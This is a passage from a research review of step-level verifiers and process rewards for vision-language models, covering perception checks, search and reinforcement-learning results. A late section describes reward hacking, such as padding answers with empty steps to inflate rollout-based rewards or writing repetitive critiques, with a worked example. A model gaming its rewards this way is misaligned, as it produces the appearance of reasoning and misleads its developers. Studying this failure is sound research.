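$$V_k = \log p(h_k \mid \text{image}, q, h_{<k}) - \log p(h_k \mid \text{blank image}, q, h_{<k})$$

where $q$ is the question and $h_{<k}$ the earlier steps. "The 2024 bar is at 50" should be much more likely with the chart in view than with a blank image, while "50 − 40 = 10" should be about equally likely with either once the text contains the two numbers. A clustering rule finds the cut-off that best divides the scores into a high and a low group.

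This separation agreed with a GPT model's labels for 76.2% of steps. It is useful but rough, since 68.6% of the steps were reasoning and labeling every step as reasoning would have agreed almost as often. It also doesn't show whether a step is correct, because a reading of 55 may depend on the image just as much as a reading of 50.

During training, their method, PDCR, instead bases the reward on how much each step raises the model's log-probability of the known correct answer. For each step, it adds up the gains from that step onwards, giving less weight to later ones. It then rescales these totals to run from 0 to 1, separately for perception and reasoning steps. Suppose the totals run from −4 to 6 for reasoning steps and from 0 to 1 for perception steps. The best and worst perception steps get 1 and 0 when rescaled separately, but would get 0.5 and 0.4, which are hard to tell apart, if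 all the steps were rescaled together.

Yoon's team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same questions as Li's team. With PDCR, the model averaged 52.9 over seven benchmarks, compared with 52.2 when they rescaled all steps together and 51.5 when they rewarded only the final answer. Dividing the steps at random gave 52.3, so identifying perception steps correctly added about 0.6 points, and it added 1.1 points for the 3-billion-parameter model.

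Like the description reward in Vision-SR1, this reward gives credit to whatever leads to the right answer. If the model misreads the bars as 20 and 25, the probability it assigns to the correct answer, 25%, may rise, and the misreading is then rewarded.

*A Nash Equilibrium Framework For Training-Free Multimodal Step Verification* assigns the checks to separate judges. A visual judge scores whether the image supports a step, a logical judge whether it follows from earlier steps, and a contextual judge whether it stays on the question. None of them sees the others' scores. A formula then moves each score towards the other two:

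$$s_i^* = \frac{\bar{s}_{-i}^* + \lambda_i \hat{s}_i}{1 + \lambda_i}$$

Here $\hat{s}_i$ is the judge's original score, $\bar{s}_{-i}^*$ is the average of the other two judges' adjusted scores, and a larger $\lambda_i$ keeps the judge's adjusted score closer to its original one. The value of $\lambda_i$ is 1.5 for the visual judge, 1.0 for the logical judge and 0.8 for the contextual judge. The system accepts a step if the mean of the adjusted scores is above 0.6 and the scores differ from that mean by less than 0.1 on average.

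Suppose the visual judge gives the misread description 0.2 and the other two judges give it 0.9. The adjusted scores are 0.41, 0.73 and 0.72. Their mean of 0.62 is high enough, but the system rejects the step because the scores differ from the mean by 0.14 on average. The original scores also suggest that the error is a misreading, since the visual score is low and the logical score is high. The system does not use this information to correct the step, and only chooses among three candidates for each step.

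When Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote the steps, accuracy rose on all six benchmarks, by 2.4 to 6.0 points on five of them and by 22.2 points on CV-Bench-2D. The base score on CV-Bench-2D was only 49.3%, which again looks too low compared with the result Kancheti's team got with a smaller Qwen model. The whole procedure took 3.8 times as long as ordinary answering.

It is unclear how much the formula contributes. The paper compares how many steps the formula and plain averaging each accept, but not their accuracy. A test of different acceptance thresholds used only about 50 questions. With thresholds of 1 and 10, the system rejected every candidate and fell back on the same ranking rule, yet it scored 60.8% in one case and 70.6% in the other. Chance alone can evidently change the result by about 10 points in a test this small.

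### Finding the stage that failed

A diagnostic test can concentrate on where an answer went wrong without having to improve it. *VERIFY* (Bi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) collects 600 visual puzzles, mostly from China's civil service examination, in which the solver has to find a pattern in a series of figures. Three people annotated the reasoning for each puzzle and resolved their disagreements. The reference solutions have three stages: recognising the relevant features, abstracting a pattern from them, and deducing the answer. A language model divides each response into the same stages and compares each stage with the human version.

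All seven models scored below the 25% expected from guessing. OpenAI's o1 did best with 21.5%, and LLaVA-CoT scored 21.0%. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, and the comparison of stages is more informative. Models that recognised the right features also tended to find the right pattern, but finding the pattern less reliably predicted whether they would deduce the answer.

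Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *See, Think, Use*, add a third kind of failure, in which a model sees the evidence and can reason about it but doesn't use it when answering. They test seeing by asking the model to draw a box around every instance of the object in question, and thinking by replacing the image with a correct written description. To test use, they take two versions of an image that call for different answers and check whether the model's answer changes when its own boxes change.

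For example, when an edited picture shows a pig with an extra leg, Qwen3-VL-8B draws a box around every leg but still gives the usual number of legs. The table shows how its direct answers split on three datasets. BEAF pairs photographs with copies that lack one object, V* asks about small objects in large images, and VLMs-are-Biased shows familiar things with altered details.

| Outcome | BEAF | V* | VLMs-are-Biased |
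|---|---|---|---|
| Correct boxes, correct answer | 75.4% | 22.5% | 2.1% |
| Wrong boxes, correct answer | 10.7% | 36.6% | 2.1% |
| Correct boxes, wrong answer | 2.1% | 2.6% | 26.5% |
| Wrong boxes, wrong answer | 11.8% | 38.2% | 69.3% |

On VLMs-are-Biased, the model answered every question correctly when a person's description replaced the image, so reasoning was not the problem. But when its boxes changed between the original and the edited image, its answer changed only 10.9% of the time, compared with 92.2% on BEAF. In a staged answer, the model might show this failure by describing five legs and then concluding that there are four, which a check of the text alone could catch.

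One weakness of the box test is that a model may see an object without being able to draw an accurate box around it. InternVL3.5-8B answered 52.9% of the V* questions correctly but drew correct boxes for only 0.5% of them. It scored 35.1% without the images, so it was getting some information from them that its boxes did not reflect.

Correctly diagnosing a model's error helps in choosing a remedy. On V*, giving Qwen3-VL-8B more visual tokens raised accuracy from 59.2% to 82.7%, while having it reason before answering made almost no difference. On the geometry problems in MathVerse, reasoning raised accuracy from 54.1% to 72.5%, while more visual tokens raised it only to 56.2%. Ding and colleagues then chose a remedy for each MathVerse problem according to which test the model had failed. Accuracy was 72.0% with the chosen remedies and 56.0% with the opposite ones. Choosing the remedies this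 way required the answer key, which would not be available in ordinary use.

### When a description leaves something out

A description can be true and still omit a detail the problem requires. To measure the effect, Ding's team tested Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVerse problems. It scored 72.5% with the image, 75.9% with a human-written text version of the problem and 60.3% with its own description. InternVL3.5-8B scored 66.5%, 71.1% and 58.9%. Text can evidently convey what these problems require, but the models' own descriptions often do not. Ding's team asked the models to include every number and label in the figure, so the shortfall comes from missing or wrong details, but the test does not distinguish between them.

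A check that compares only the stated claims with the image cannot detect such omissions. PerceptEval also checks captions without considering the question, so it could accept an accurate caption of the chart that never mentions the 2024 bar. If the conclusion were wrong, the method would count the error as a reasoning failure. Regenerating the reasoning from that caption might not help, although the model still receives the image when it tries again.

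Hiding the image, as in Vision-SR1, exposes omissions in the model's description. Li and colleagues counted how often a model answered correctly even though Gemini 2.5 Flash could not get the correct answer from that description. They call this the language shortcut rate and interpret it as guessing from the text. But the rate would also include cases where the model left a detail out of its description and then took it from the image while reasoning.

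For the 3-billion-parameter model, the published rates on the seven benchmarks average 8.4% with the description reward and 9.1% without it. The 7-billion-parameter model averages 8.7% either way. The paper's own averages are somewhat higher and show a small improvement for both models, but they do not match the individual figures. Li's team acknowledges that some gains from reinforcement learning may come from better use of shortcuts rather than better perception.

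In EVPV, a model could also avoid a check by marking a step as not needing the image. Human reviewers looked for this in 1,780 steps. Among the steps that needed the image, InternVL2.5-8B failed to declare it for 10.6% and InternVL2.5-38B for 1.2%. *Grounding the Score* argues that models would gain little by learning to hide their reliance on the image, because a separate verifier assigns the step scores. But the models reviewed had not been trained against the verifier, so the review does not show how they would behave if they were. The paper recommends adding an external detector for undeclared visual claims.

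### When the checker makes the same mistake

The check against the image works only if the checker detects what the writer missed. In the three-judge scheme, the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, writes the steps and acts as all three judges. Different prompts can direct it to different problems, but they do not improve its ability to read images. If it reads the bar as 55 both when writing the steps and when acting as the visual judge, all three judges may give the description 0.9, and their agreement will look like strong evidence. The paper says the method depends on judges with diverse perspectives and lists its reliance on the quality of the underlying model as a limitation.

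EVPV uses a separately trained extractor, and its developers had people check the extracted facts for 534 questions. The image supported 82% of the facts, and the extracted facts included 92% of those needed for a solution. Relations were the least reliable, with 74% correct. The developers consider this level of error acceptable given small print and subtle geometry. If the extractor misses a fact, a true claim about it gets no support and lowers the reliability of the whole solution. Step verification also got steadily worse as the developers deliberately corrupted more of the facts. The audit does not show how often the extractor and the writer make the same mistake, which would go undetected.

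VERIFY has a similar gap. It has no human-written reference for the raw details a model perceives, so Bi and colleagues scored perception by how closely the models agreed with one another. If most of the models misread the same line, the misreading raises their scores.

Bi's team also found that language models scored solutions too highly when they compared whole solutions with the human reasoning. In a sample of 40 puzzles, o1 answered six correctly, yet three judge models gave its reasoning average scores between 6.35 and 8.35 out of 10. Two of the judges gave higher scores when the response included its final choice, even though most of those choices were wrong. Bi and colleagues attribute the high scores mainly to superficial similarity and completeness, though some of the reasoning may have been sound despite a wrong answer. They divided the solutions into stages partly to avoid inflated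 scores.

### Going back to the image

Describing the image only once, at the start, requires the model to know in advance what it will need. EVPV and PDCR do not require this, because any step can refer to the image. To test whether a second look helps, Ding's team had the model draw a box, cropped the image around it, and asked the question again with both the full image and the crop.

On V*, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B from 82.7% to 88.5%, because its boxes usually contained the target. InternVL3.5-8B rarely located the target and fell from 69.6% to 67.0%. On BEAF questions about removed objects, Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 82.1% to 76.3%. It sometimes drew a box where the object had been, and in those cases the closer look lowered its accuracy from 46.7% to 18.7%.

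Putting the box coordinates in the prompt, without a crop, had an even stronger effect. On the altered objects in VLMs-are-Biased, it raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 8.1% to 29.8%, because the model followed its own correct boxes instead of the familiar number. On BEAF, whenever the model had boxed an object that had been removed, it answered that the object was present. The model followed what it had already written, as in Zhang's experiments with false sentences.

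A system would therefore benefit from knowing when its own description or boxes are wrong. Ding and colleagues tried to predict this from signals that take little compute, such as the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer and whether the answer stayed the same without the image. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the signals predicted wrong boxes fairly well, scoring between 0.74 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.50, no better than chance, at predicting which MathVerse problems the model could not solve from its own description.

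## What do step scores add in search and in training?

Step scores usually make answers a little more accurate. In search, where a system writes several candidates and keeps one, scoring each step as the model writes it can work better or worse than scoring finished answers. In training, rewarding steps has typically added 1 to 2 points of accuracy compared with rewarding only the final answer. Step rewards can also lower accuracy if the model learns to write steps that score well without solving the problem.

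### Searching by answer, step or stage

Best-of-N compares only finished answers. If the model misreads the 2024 bar as 55 in all eight of its answers, even a perfect verifier has no correct one to pick. In a step-by-step search, the model writes several versions of the first step, the verifier picks one, and the model writes several versions of the second step that continue from it. This can remove a misreading before the model builds on it. But if the verifier picks a bad step, every later candidate contains it.

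Xu and colleagues designed a search for LLaVA-CoT that can undo such a choice. It compares candidates at the end of each stage, where a thought is complete, and returns to the previous stage if the results are poor. With their settings, it works as follows:

1. The model writes one summary. Summaries were usually good already, so the search does not compare them.
2. The model writes four captions, and a reward model picks the best two.
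3. The model writes two reasoning passages from each of these captions, and the reward model scores all four passages.
4. If the passages score too low, the model goes back and writes four new captions, then new reasoning. It can do this up to three times, and the earlier passages stay in the running.
5. The model writes one conclusion from each of the two best reasoning passages, and the system returns the conclusion with the higher score.

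The threshold for going back is

$$\text{mean} + 0.2533 \times \text{standard deviation} = -0.77 + 0.2533 \times 2.08 \approx -0.24$$

If the scores follow a normal distribution, 40% of reasoning passages exceed this threshold. The paper's main text requires at least one passage to pass, but the appendix seems to require two. If each of the four passages in the first round had an independent 40% chance of passing, the search would go back after that round on 13% of questions under the one-passage rule and 48% under the two-passage rule.

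The search raised LLaVA-CoT's average on six benchmarks from 62.4 to 65.5, with gains ranging from 1.3 points on HallusionBench to 4.9 on MMStar. Xu's team had used MMStar to calculate the mean and standard deviation for the threshold. This did not require the correct answers, so it probably helped little, but using a separate set of questions would have been cleaner. The search also fixed the wine example, in which LLaVA-CoT had found both prices but never added them. The selected reasoning includes the sum and reaches the correct total of $249.98.

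An ordinary answer has four passages, one per stage. The search generates 11 passages if it never goes back and 35 if it goes back three times, and the reward model has to score most of them. On MMStar, best-of-N and a stage-wise search that never goes back both stopped improving at about 10,000 seconds of computing on one server, while the full method kept improving. However, Xu's team tried only three or four settings of each method, and best-of-N chose from at most eight answers.

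The reward model in these tests was InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward, which its developers trained to match human preferences, not to find wrong steps. It might score a fluent caption that misreads the bar as 55 above a clumsy one that correctly reads it as 50. Going back to an earlier step does not help either if the model cannot read the image. Xu and colleagues report that LLaVA-CoT sometimes got lost when it went back, or invented details to reach an answer.

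### Searching with a step verifier

Chen and colleagues, whose training data with structured steps worked about as well as unstructured reasoning, did train a step verifier. In their method, Chain-of-Step, each step has a name, a thought and a reflection, as described earlier. The 300,000 training examples came from 17 datasets and had five to ten steps each.

The verifier is a 38-billion-parameter version of InternVL2.5. It was trained on 200,000 examples, half labeled using 16 rollouts per step and half labeled by GPT-4o. On new questions, it agreed with such labels for 87.3% of steps, compared with 85.7% for an 8-billion-parameter verifier.

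GPT-4o rated each step good, neutral or bad. Neutral steps had minor flaws or made only general remarks. Chen's team counted a neutral step as correct if the solution's final answer was right and incorrect if it was wrong. A remark such as "I will compare the two bars" could therefore receive either label, depending on what the model wrote later.

Although Chen's search is called step-level beam search, it keeps only the best step each time. Sampling N versions of every step produces about as much text as N complete answers. It may still take longer, because the model has to wait for the verifier after each step, whereas with best-of-N it can write all the answers at once. With up to 64 candidates on M3CoT and MMStar, choosing among finished answers with the verifier worked better than majority voting, and step-level search was consistently better than both.

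Chen's team also varied how much the steps counted when choosing among 16 finished answers to each M3CoT question. Each answer's rating combined the average score of its steps with the score of its final answer. Accuracy was highest when the rating used both scores rather than either one alone. In most later experiments, the steps had a weight of 20%.

### Are whole answers easier to judge than steps?

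Ong, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning*, tested almost the same step-by-step search and found it worse than scoring whole answers. To build their training set, they had GPT-4.1 write solutions with numbered perception steps followed by numbered reasoning steps, and o4-mini then judged each step. The set has 290,000 solutions with 1.32 million steps. About 17% of the steps are wrong, and 86% of those errors are perception errors.

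They trained verifiers with 3 and 7 billion parameters and used them in three ways. In the step-by-step search, the verifier picked the next step each time. In the other two, it judged finished answers, either by averaging the scores of their steps or by treating the whole solution as one step and giving it a single score. These are the averages over four benchmarks with the larger verifier:

| Model writing the answers | One answer | Step-by-step search | Average of step scores | Whole-answer score | Majority voting |
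|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.24 | 51.70 | 50.97 | 54.63 | 53.54 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.67 | 52.07 | 52.70 | 55.91 | 53.17 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 51.31 | 58.86 | 57.47 | 59.62 | 59.68 |

A single score for the whole answer worked better for every model than step-by-step search or the average of step scores. Step-by-step search beat the average for two of the three models here, although Ong and colleagues write that it was consistently the worst. They suggest that the best-looking next step does not always lead to the best solution, and that a verifier scores more reliably when given the whole answer.

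The lead over majority voting is less secure. Ong's team trained each verifier twice, once on all the data and once on a balanced selection, and the whole-answer column uses whichever version did better on each benchmark. If the full-data version is used for every benchmark, the averages are 53.96, 55.55 and 59.23. Majority voting is then ahead for the largest model and only 0.4 points behind for Qwen.

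Whole-answer scoring did not help every verifier. When Ong's team used VisualPRM instead, whole-answer scoring worked slightly better than averaging the step scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but about 1 point worse for three other models.

Chen's team may have had more success with step-by-step search because their verifier was better. A more accurate verifier makes fewer wrong choices, which the search cannot undo. Theirs was more than five times the size of Ong's larger one and had trained on solutions in the same template. M3CoT, one of their two test benchmarks, also supplied training questions. When Ong's team let an untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B judge its own next steps, accuracy fell below that of a single answer on all four benchmarks.

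Examples of misread images were important to the verifiers' training. Ong and colleagues tested this by leaving solutions with perception errors out of the training data. The average score fell from 55.55 to 52.48 when the 7-billion-parameter verifier chose among Gemma 3 12B's answers. They also gave the verifier 1,000 correct image descriptions and 1,000 with one small change. It scored 70.3 after the full training and 33.3 after training without the perception errors, the same score it would get by approving every description.

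### Training on better steps

Chen's team also used their verifier to train the model, through direct preference optimization (DPO). This method uses pairs of answers to the same question and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. The model wrote 16 answers per question, and the verifier's scores determined which answers to pair. Each of three rounds used about 20,000 pairs whose scores were clearly different. The table compares three ways of choosing the preferred answer, all starting from the model that had learned to write structured steps:

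| How the preferred answer was chosen | MathVista | MMStar | M3CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 51.4 | 54.7 | 67.4 |
| Verifier's score for the final answer | 53.1 | 57.3 | 69.7 |
| Whether the final answer was right | 53.5 | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Verifier's scores for steps and final answer | 54.7 | 58.9 | 71.7 |

Most of the improvement came from preferring correct answers. Using the verifier's scores for both steps and answers added another 0.8 to 1.7 points. Its scores for final answers were a poorer guide than the known answers, so the extra gain must have come from the step scores.

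The result also held for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. The average score across the three benchmarks was 61.2 with outcome rewards and 63.0 with rewards from the verifier.

Fine-tuning the model took about nine hours on a server with eight A800 GPUs, and the three rounds of preference training took about six hours. These times don't include running the rollouts for the verifier's labels or training the verifier, which used 16 A800 GPUs.

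Chen's team also tried even more detailed feedback, choosing a preferred and a rejected version of every step. Accuracy fell below its level before preference training, to 64.8 on M3CoT and 50.7 on MathVista. The two versions followed from the same good beginning and were often equally good, so learning to avoid the rejected version also made the model less likely to write the preferred one.

### What would isolate the effect of dividing the answer?

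As evidence for their template, Chen and colleagues compare it with unstructured reasoning after both models had gone through reinforcement learning. The structured model averaged 61.8 and the unstructured one 60.2. But only the structured model received step rewards, because the team considered the other model's steps impossible to score separately. The structured model with outcome rewards, from the preference-training experiment, helps to separate the two effects:

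| Training text | Outcome reward | Step and answer scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured reasoning | 60.2 | Not tested |
| Structured steps | 60.5 | 61.8 |

With the same kind of reward, structure added 0.3 points, the same as after fine-tuning. Most of the difference between 60.2 and 61.8 therefore came with the step rewards. It is unclear whether those rewards needed the template, since a program can split ordinary prose at line breaks or sentence ends. The missing experiment is to split the unstructured answers this way, label the resulting steps by the same methods, train a verifier on them and use its scores as rewards.

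Even that experiment would change the wording of the answers as well as where the steps are divided. To isolate the effect of segmentation, researchers would need to divide one set of answers in several ways, as in the verifier test proposed earlier, and then compare models trained on the scores from each division's verifier. If those models were equally accurate, a developer could use whichever division is easiest for people to check.

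The verifier also complicates the result, because it was almost five times the size of the model in training and half its labels came from GPT-4o. The step rewards may have helped by passing on the judgement of stronger models rather than by scoring each step separately. A fair control would have the same verifier read the whole solution and give it one score. Chen's test of final-answer scores is not quite the same, because it does not assess the reasoning. Ong's results on whole answers make this control especially worthwhile.

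### Step rewards from rollouts

Wu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *ProcessThinker*, avoid a separate verifier by running rollouts during training. They worked with video questions and Qwen3-VL-8B. A larger model first rewrote existing solutions so that every step stood between tags, and the 8-billion-parameter model learned the format from 19,000 of them. In the reinforcement learning that followed, it wrote four answers to each of 1,250 questions. It then ran four rollouts from the end of every step, and the average success rate over the steps became the reward:

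$$R_{\text{proc}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the success rate from step $i$ and $K$ is the number of steps, up to six. The results averaged over four video benchmarks were:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 56.30 |
| Fine-tuned on tagged steps | 53.83 |
| Then rewarded for the final answer | 57.55 |
| Then rewarded for both | 57.91 |
| Then rewarded for steps only | 59.72 |

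Training on the format alone lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, and reinforcement learning more than made up for the drop. Replacing the final-answer reward with the step reward added 2.2 points overall and 3.8 on VideoMathQA. All the trained versions wrote tagged steps, so the format does not explain this gain.

The step reward required far more computation than the final-answer reward. Six steps with four rollouts each make 24 rollouts per answer, or 96 for the four answers to one question. With the final-answer reward, the model generated only the four answers. Wu and colleagues name this extra computation as the main limitation but give no running times. They also did not test whether the final-answer reward would work as well if the same amount of computation were used to generate more answers per question.

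### Step rewards from reference solutions

Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, use neither rollouts nor a verifier during reinforcement learning. They take one solution to each question from the VisualPRM data and keep the steps labelled correct. The model in training has to put a result in a box at the end of every step. A program compares these results with those in the reference solution, in order, and never counts the same reference step twice. If $S$ is the share of the model's steps that match, the reward for a well-formed answer is

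$$0.10 + 0.25\,C + 0.75\,C\,S\,(1 + 0.15\,A)$$

where $C$ is 1 if the final answer is right and $A$ is 1 if it agrees with the last step. If $C$ is 0, the matching steps earn nothing.

Suppose the reference solution to the bar-chart question has the results 40, 50, 10 and 25%. An answer with the same four results earns the maximum reward of about 1.21. If the model misreads the bars as 20 and 25, its difference is 5, and only the final 25% matches. That answer earns about 0.57, so the reward penalises a lucky answer without anyone having to check the chart. The model could instead divide 50 by 40 to get 1.25 and subtract 1. That method is valid, but only three of the four results match, so the answer earns about 1.00.

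The formula also gives the maximum reward to a one-step answer containing the correct 25%, because its only step matches and the reward doesn't require the model to cover the other steps in the reference. Earlier training on solutions with at least three steps, together with a penalty for drifting from the resulting model, may prevent such answers. The reference may also contain mistakes, since VisualPRM's one-success rule can let wrong steps pass.

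Li and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3-VL with 5,000 worked examples and eight answers to each of 1,000 questions. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 50.8 to 54.4 for the smallest model, 60.3 to 64.4 for the middle one and 66.2 to 70.6 for the largest. The training also included exercises in judging answers and finding a deliberately altered step. Removing one kind of exercise lowered the middle model's average by 0.9 points, and removing the other lowered it by 1.4. They did not test a version rewarded only for its final answer, so the contribution of the step reward is unknown. Using a program to compare results should take little computing, but they did not measure the time saved.

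### How a model can exploit step scores

Training makes a model better at whatever earns the reward, but a step score only approximates the quality of reasoning. The model can therefore learn to write text that scores well without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists spurious reasoning chains among the main forms of reward hacking in multimodal models.

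A model can exploit step scores by adding steps with too little content to be wrong. Suppose a model normally solves a question 75% of the time, and its reward is the success rate when continuing from each step, averaged over all steps, as in ProcessThinker. It begins with four remarks such as "I will look at the chart carefully", which leave the success rate at 75%. It then misreads a bar and calculates the wrong answer, so the rate is zero for the last two steps. The reward is still 0.5, but it would be zero without the four remarks.

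To discourage this, Wu's team limited the number of steps and withheld both the step reward and a small bonus for using more steps from any answer whose average score was below 0.5. The padded answer above would still narrowly pass, because training on steps alone does not check the answer the model actually wrote. Wu and colleagues do not report whether their model learned to pad its answers this way.

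A model can also learn to write at greater length to earn more reward. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), developers rewarded a text-only model for writing critiques similar to those people had written. Late in training, it repeated identical critiques at great length, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The developers then told the judge that compared the critiques to check for repeated arguments first.

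Asking for visual evidence can also increase reward exploitation if the check is superficial. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for correctly deciding whether to answer or refuse questions about images. When they added a keyword check for visual evidence, the share of responses that exploited the reward rose from 25.5% to 27.7% on clear cases and from 30.6% to 36.7% on ambiguous ones. In their chart experiments, using a vision-language model as the judge reduced exploitation. The two kinds of check are not directly comparable because the tasks differed, and neither experiment used step scores.

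### Looking for sudden drops

*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) presents URSA, an 8-billion-parameter model for maths problems with images, and a verifier that scores its reasoning steps. The verifier was trained on about 1.1 million solutions. For most of the wrong ones, a search with rollouts located the first error. In another 302,000 wrong solutions, Gemini 1.5 Flash had changed a detail taken from the image and continued the solution from there. Using the verifier to choose among 32 finished answers raised URSA's accuracy on MathVerse from 45.7% to 55.0%, compared with 50.7% for majority voting. The paper also reports a case where step scores lowered accuracy.

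Using the same verifier's scores directly as rewards was less successful. The URSA team trained one model with the average step score added to the final-answer reward, and another with a separate score for each step as well as the final-answer reward. Both models were less accurate than one trained by ordinary GRPO, and they wrote shorter answers with fewer steps. The team attributes this to the verifier's training labels. Solutions rarely recover after an error, so many late steps were labelled wrong, and the verifier tended to give late steps low scores, which the models could avoid by writing fewer steps.

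This conflicts with Chen's results, in which verifier scores improved GRPO. Chen's team used a much larger verifier, gave the steps a default weight of only 20%, and trained for just 100 updates. Their preference-trained model also wrote shorter reasoning at first, while training on outcomes alone made the reasoning steadily longer. Shorter reasoning is therefore not always a sign of exploitation, and the effect on accuracy shows whether it is.

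The URSA team found that the verifier could still rank answers and detect errors during reinforcement learning, even though its raw scores made poor rewards. Their solution, PS-GRPO, ignores the level of the scores and looks for a sharp fall from one step to the next:

$$\delta = \max_j \frac{r_j - r_{j+1}}{r_j}$$

Here $r_j$ is the score of step $j$. A correct answer earns 1 if the largest percentage fall in score from one step to the next is below 30%, and 0.5 otherwise. A wrong answer earns 0, whatever its step scores. For example, if the scores are 0.90, 0.85 and 0.50, the largest fall is 0.35/0.85, or 41%, so a correct answer earns 0.5.

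GRPO then compares these rewards within the group. In a group of eight with four wrong answers, two correct ones with a sharp fall and two correct ones without, the advantages are about −0.90, +0.30 and +1.51. Training still encourages the correct answers with a sharp fall, but much less than those without. If all eight answers are correct, they provide no training signal under ordinary GRPO. With PS-GRPO, if two of the eight had a sharp fall, each would have an advantage of −1.73, so training would discourage them.

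Training with PS-GRPO on 15,000 questions raised URSA's average on six benchmarks from 54.7 to 58.2. The paper reports an average improvement of 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for ordinary GRPO with the same data and number of answers. The size of the penalty for doubtful correct answers matters. When these answers received no reward at all, the average was only 56.3, about what ordinary GRPO's 3.1% improvement would produce, so trusting the verifier that much removed the advantage of using it.

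The rule can miss an error in the first step. If the model misreads both bars there and the verifier gives that step a low score, the later scores may stay low without falling further, and the answer of 25% would then earn the full reward. The formula's index starts at zero, so the calculation may include a starting value that would catch this error. If it doesn't, a template that puts the description first would put misreadings where the rule cannot detect them.
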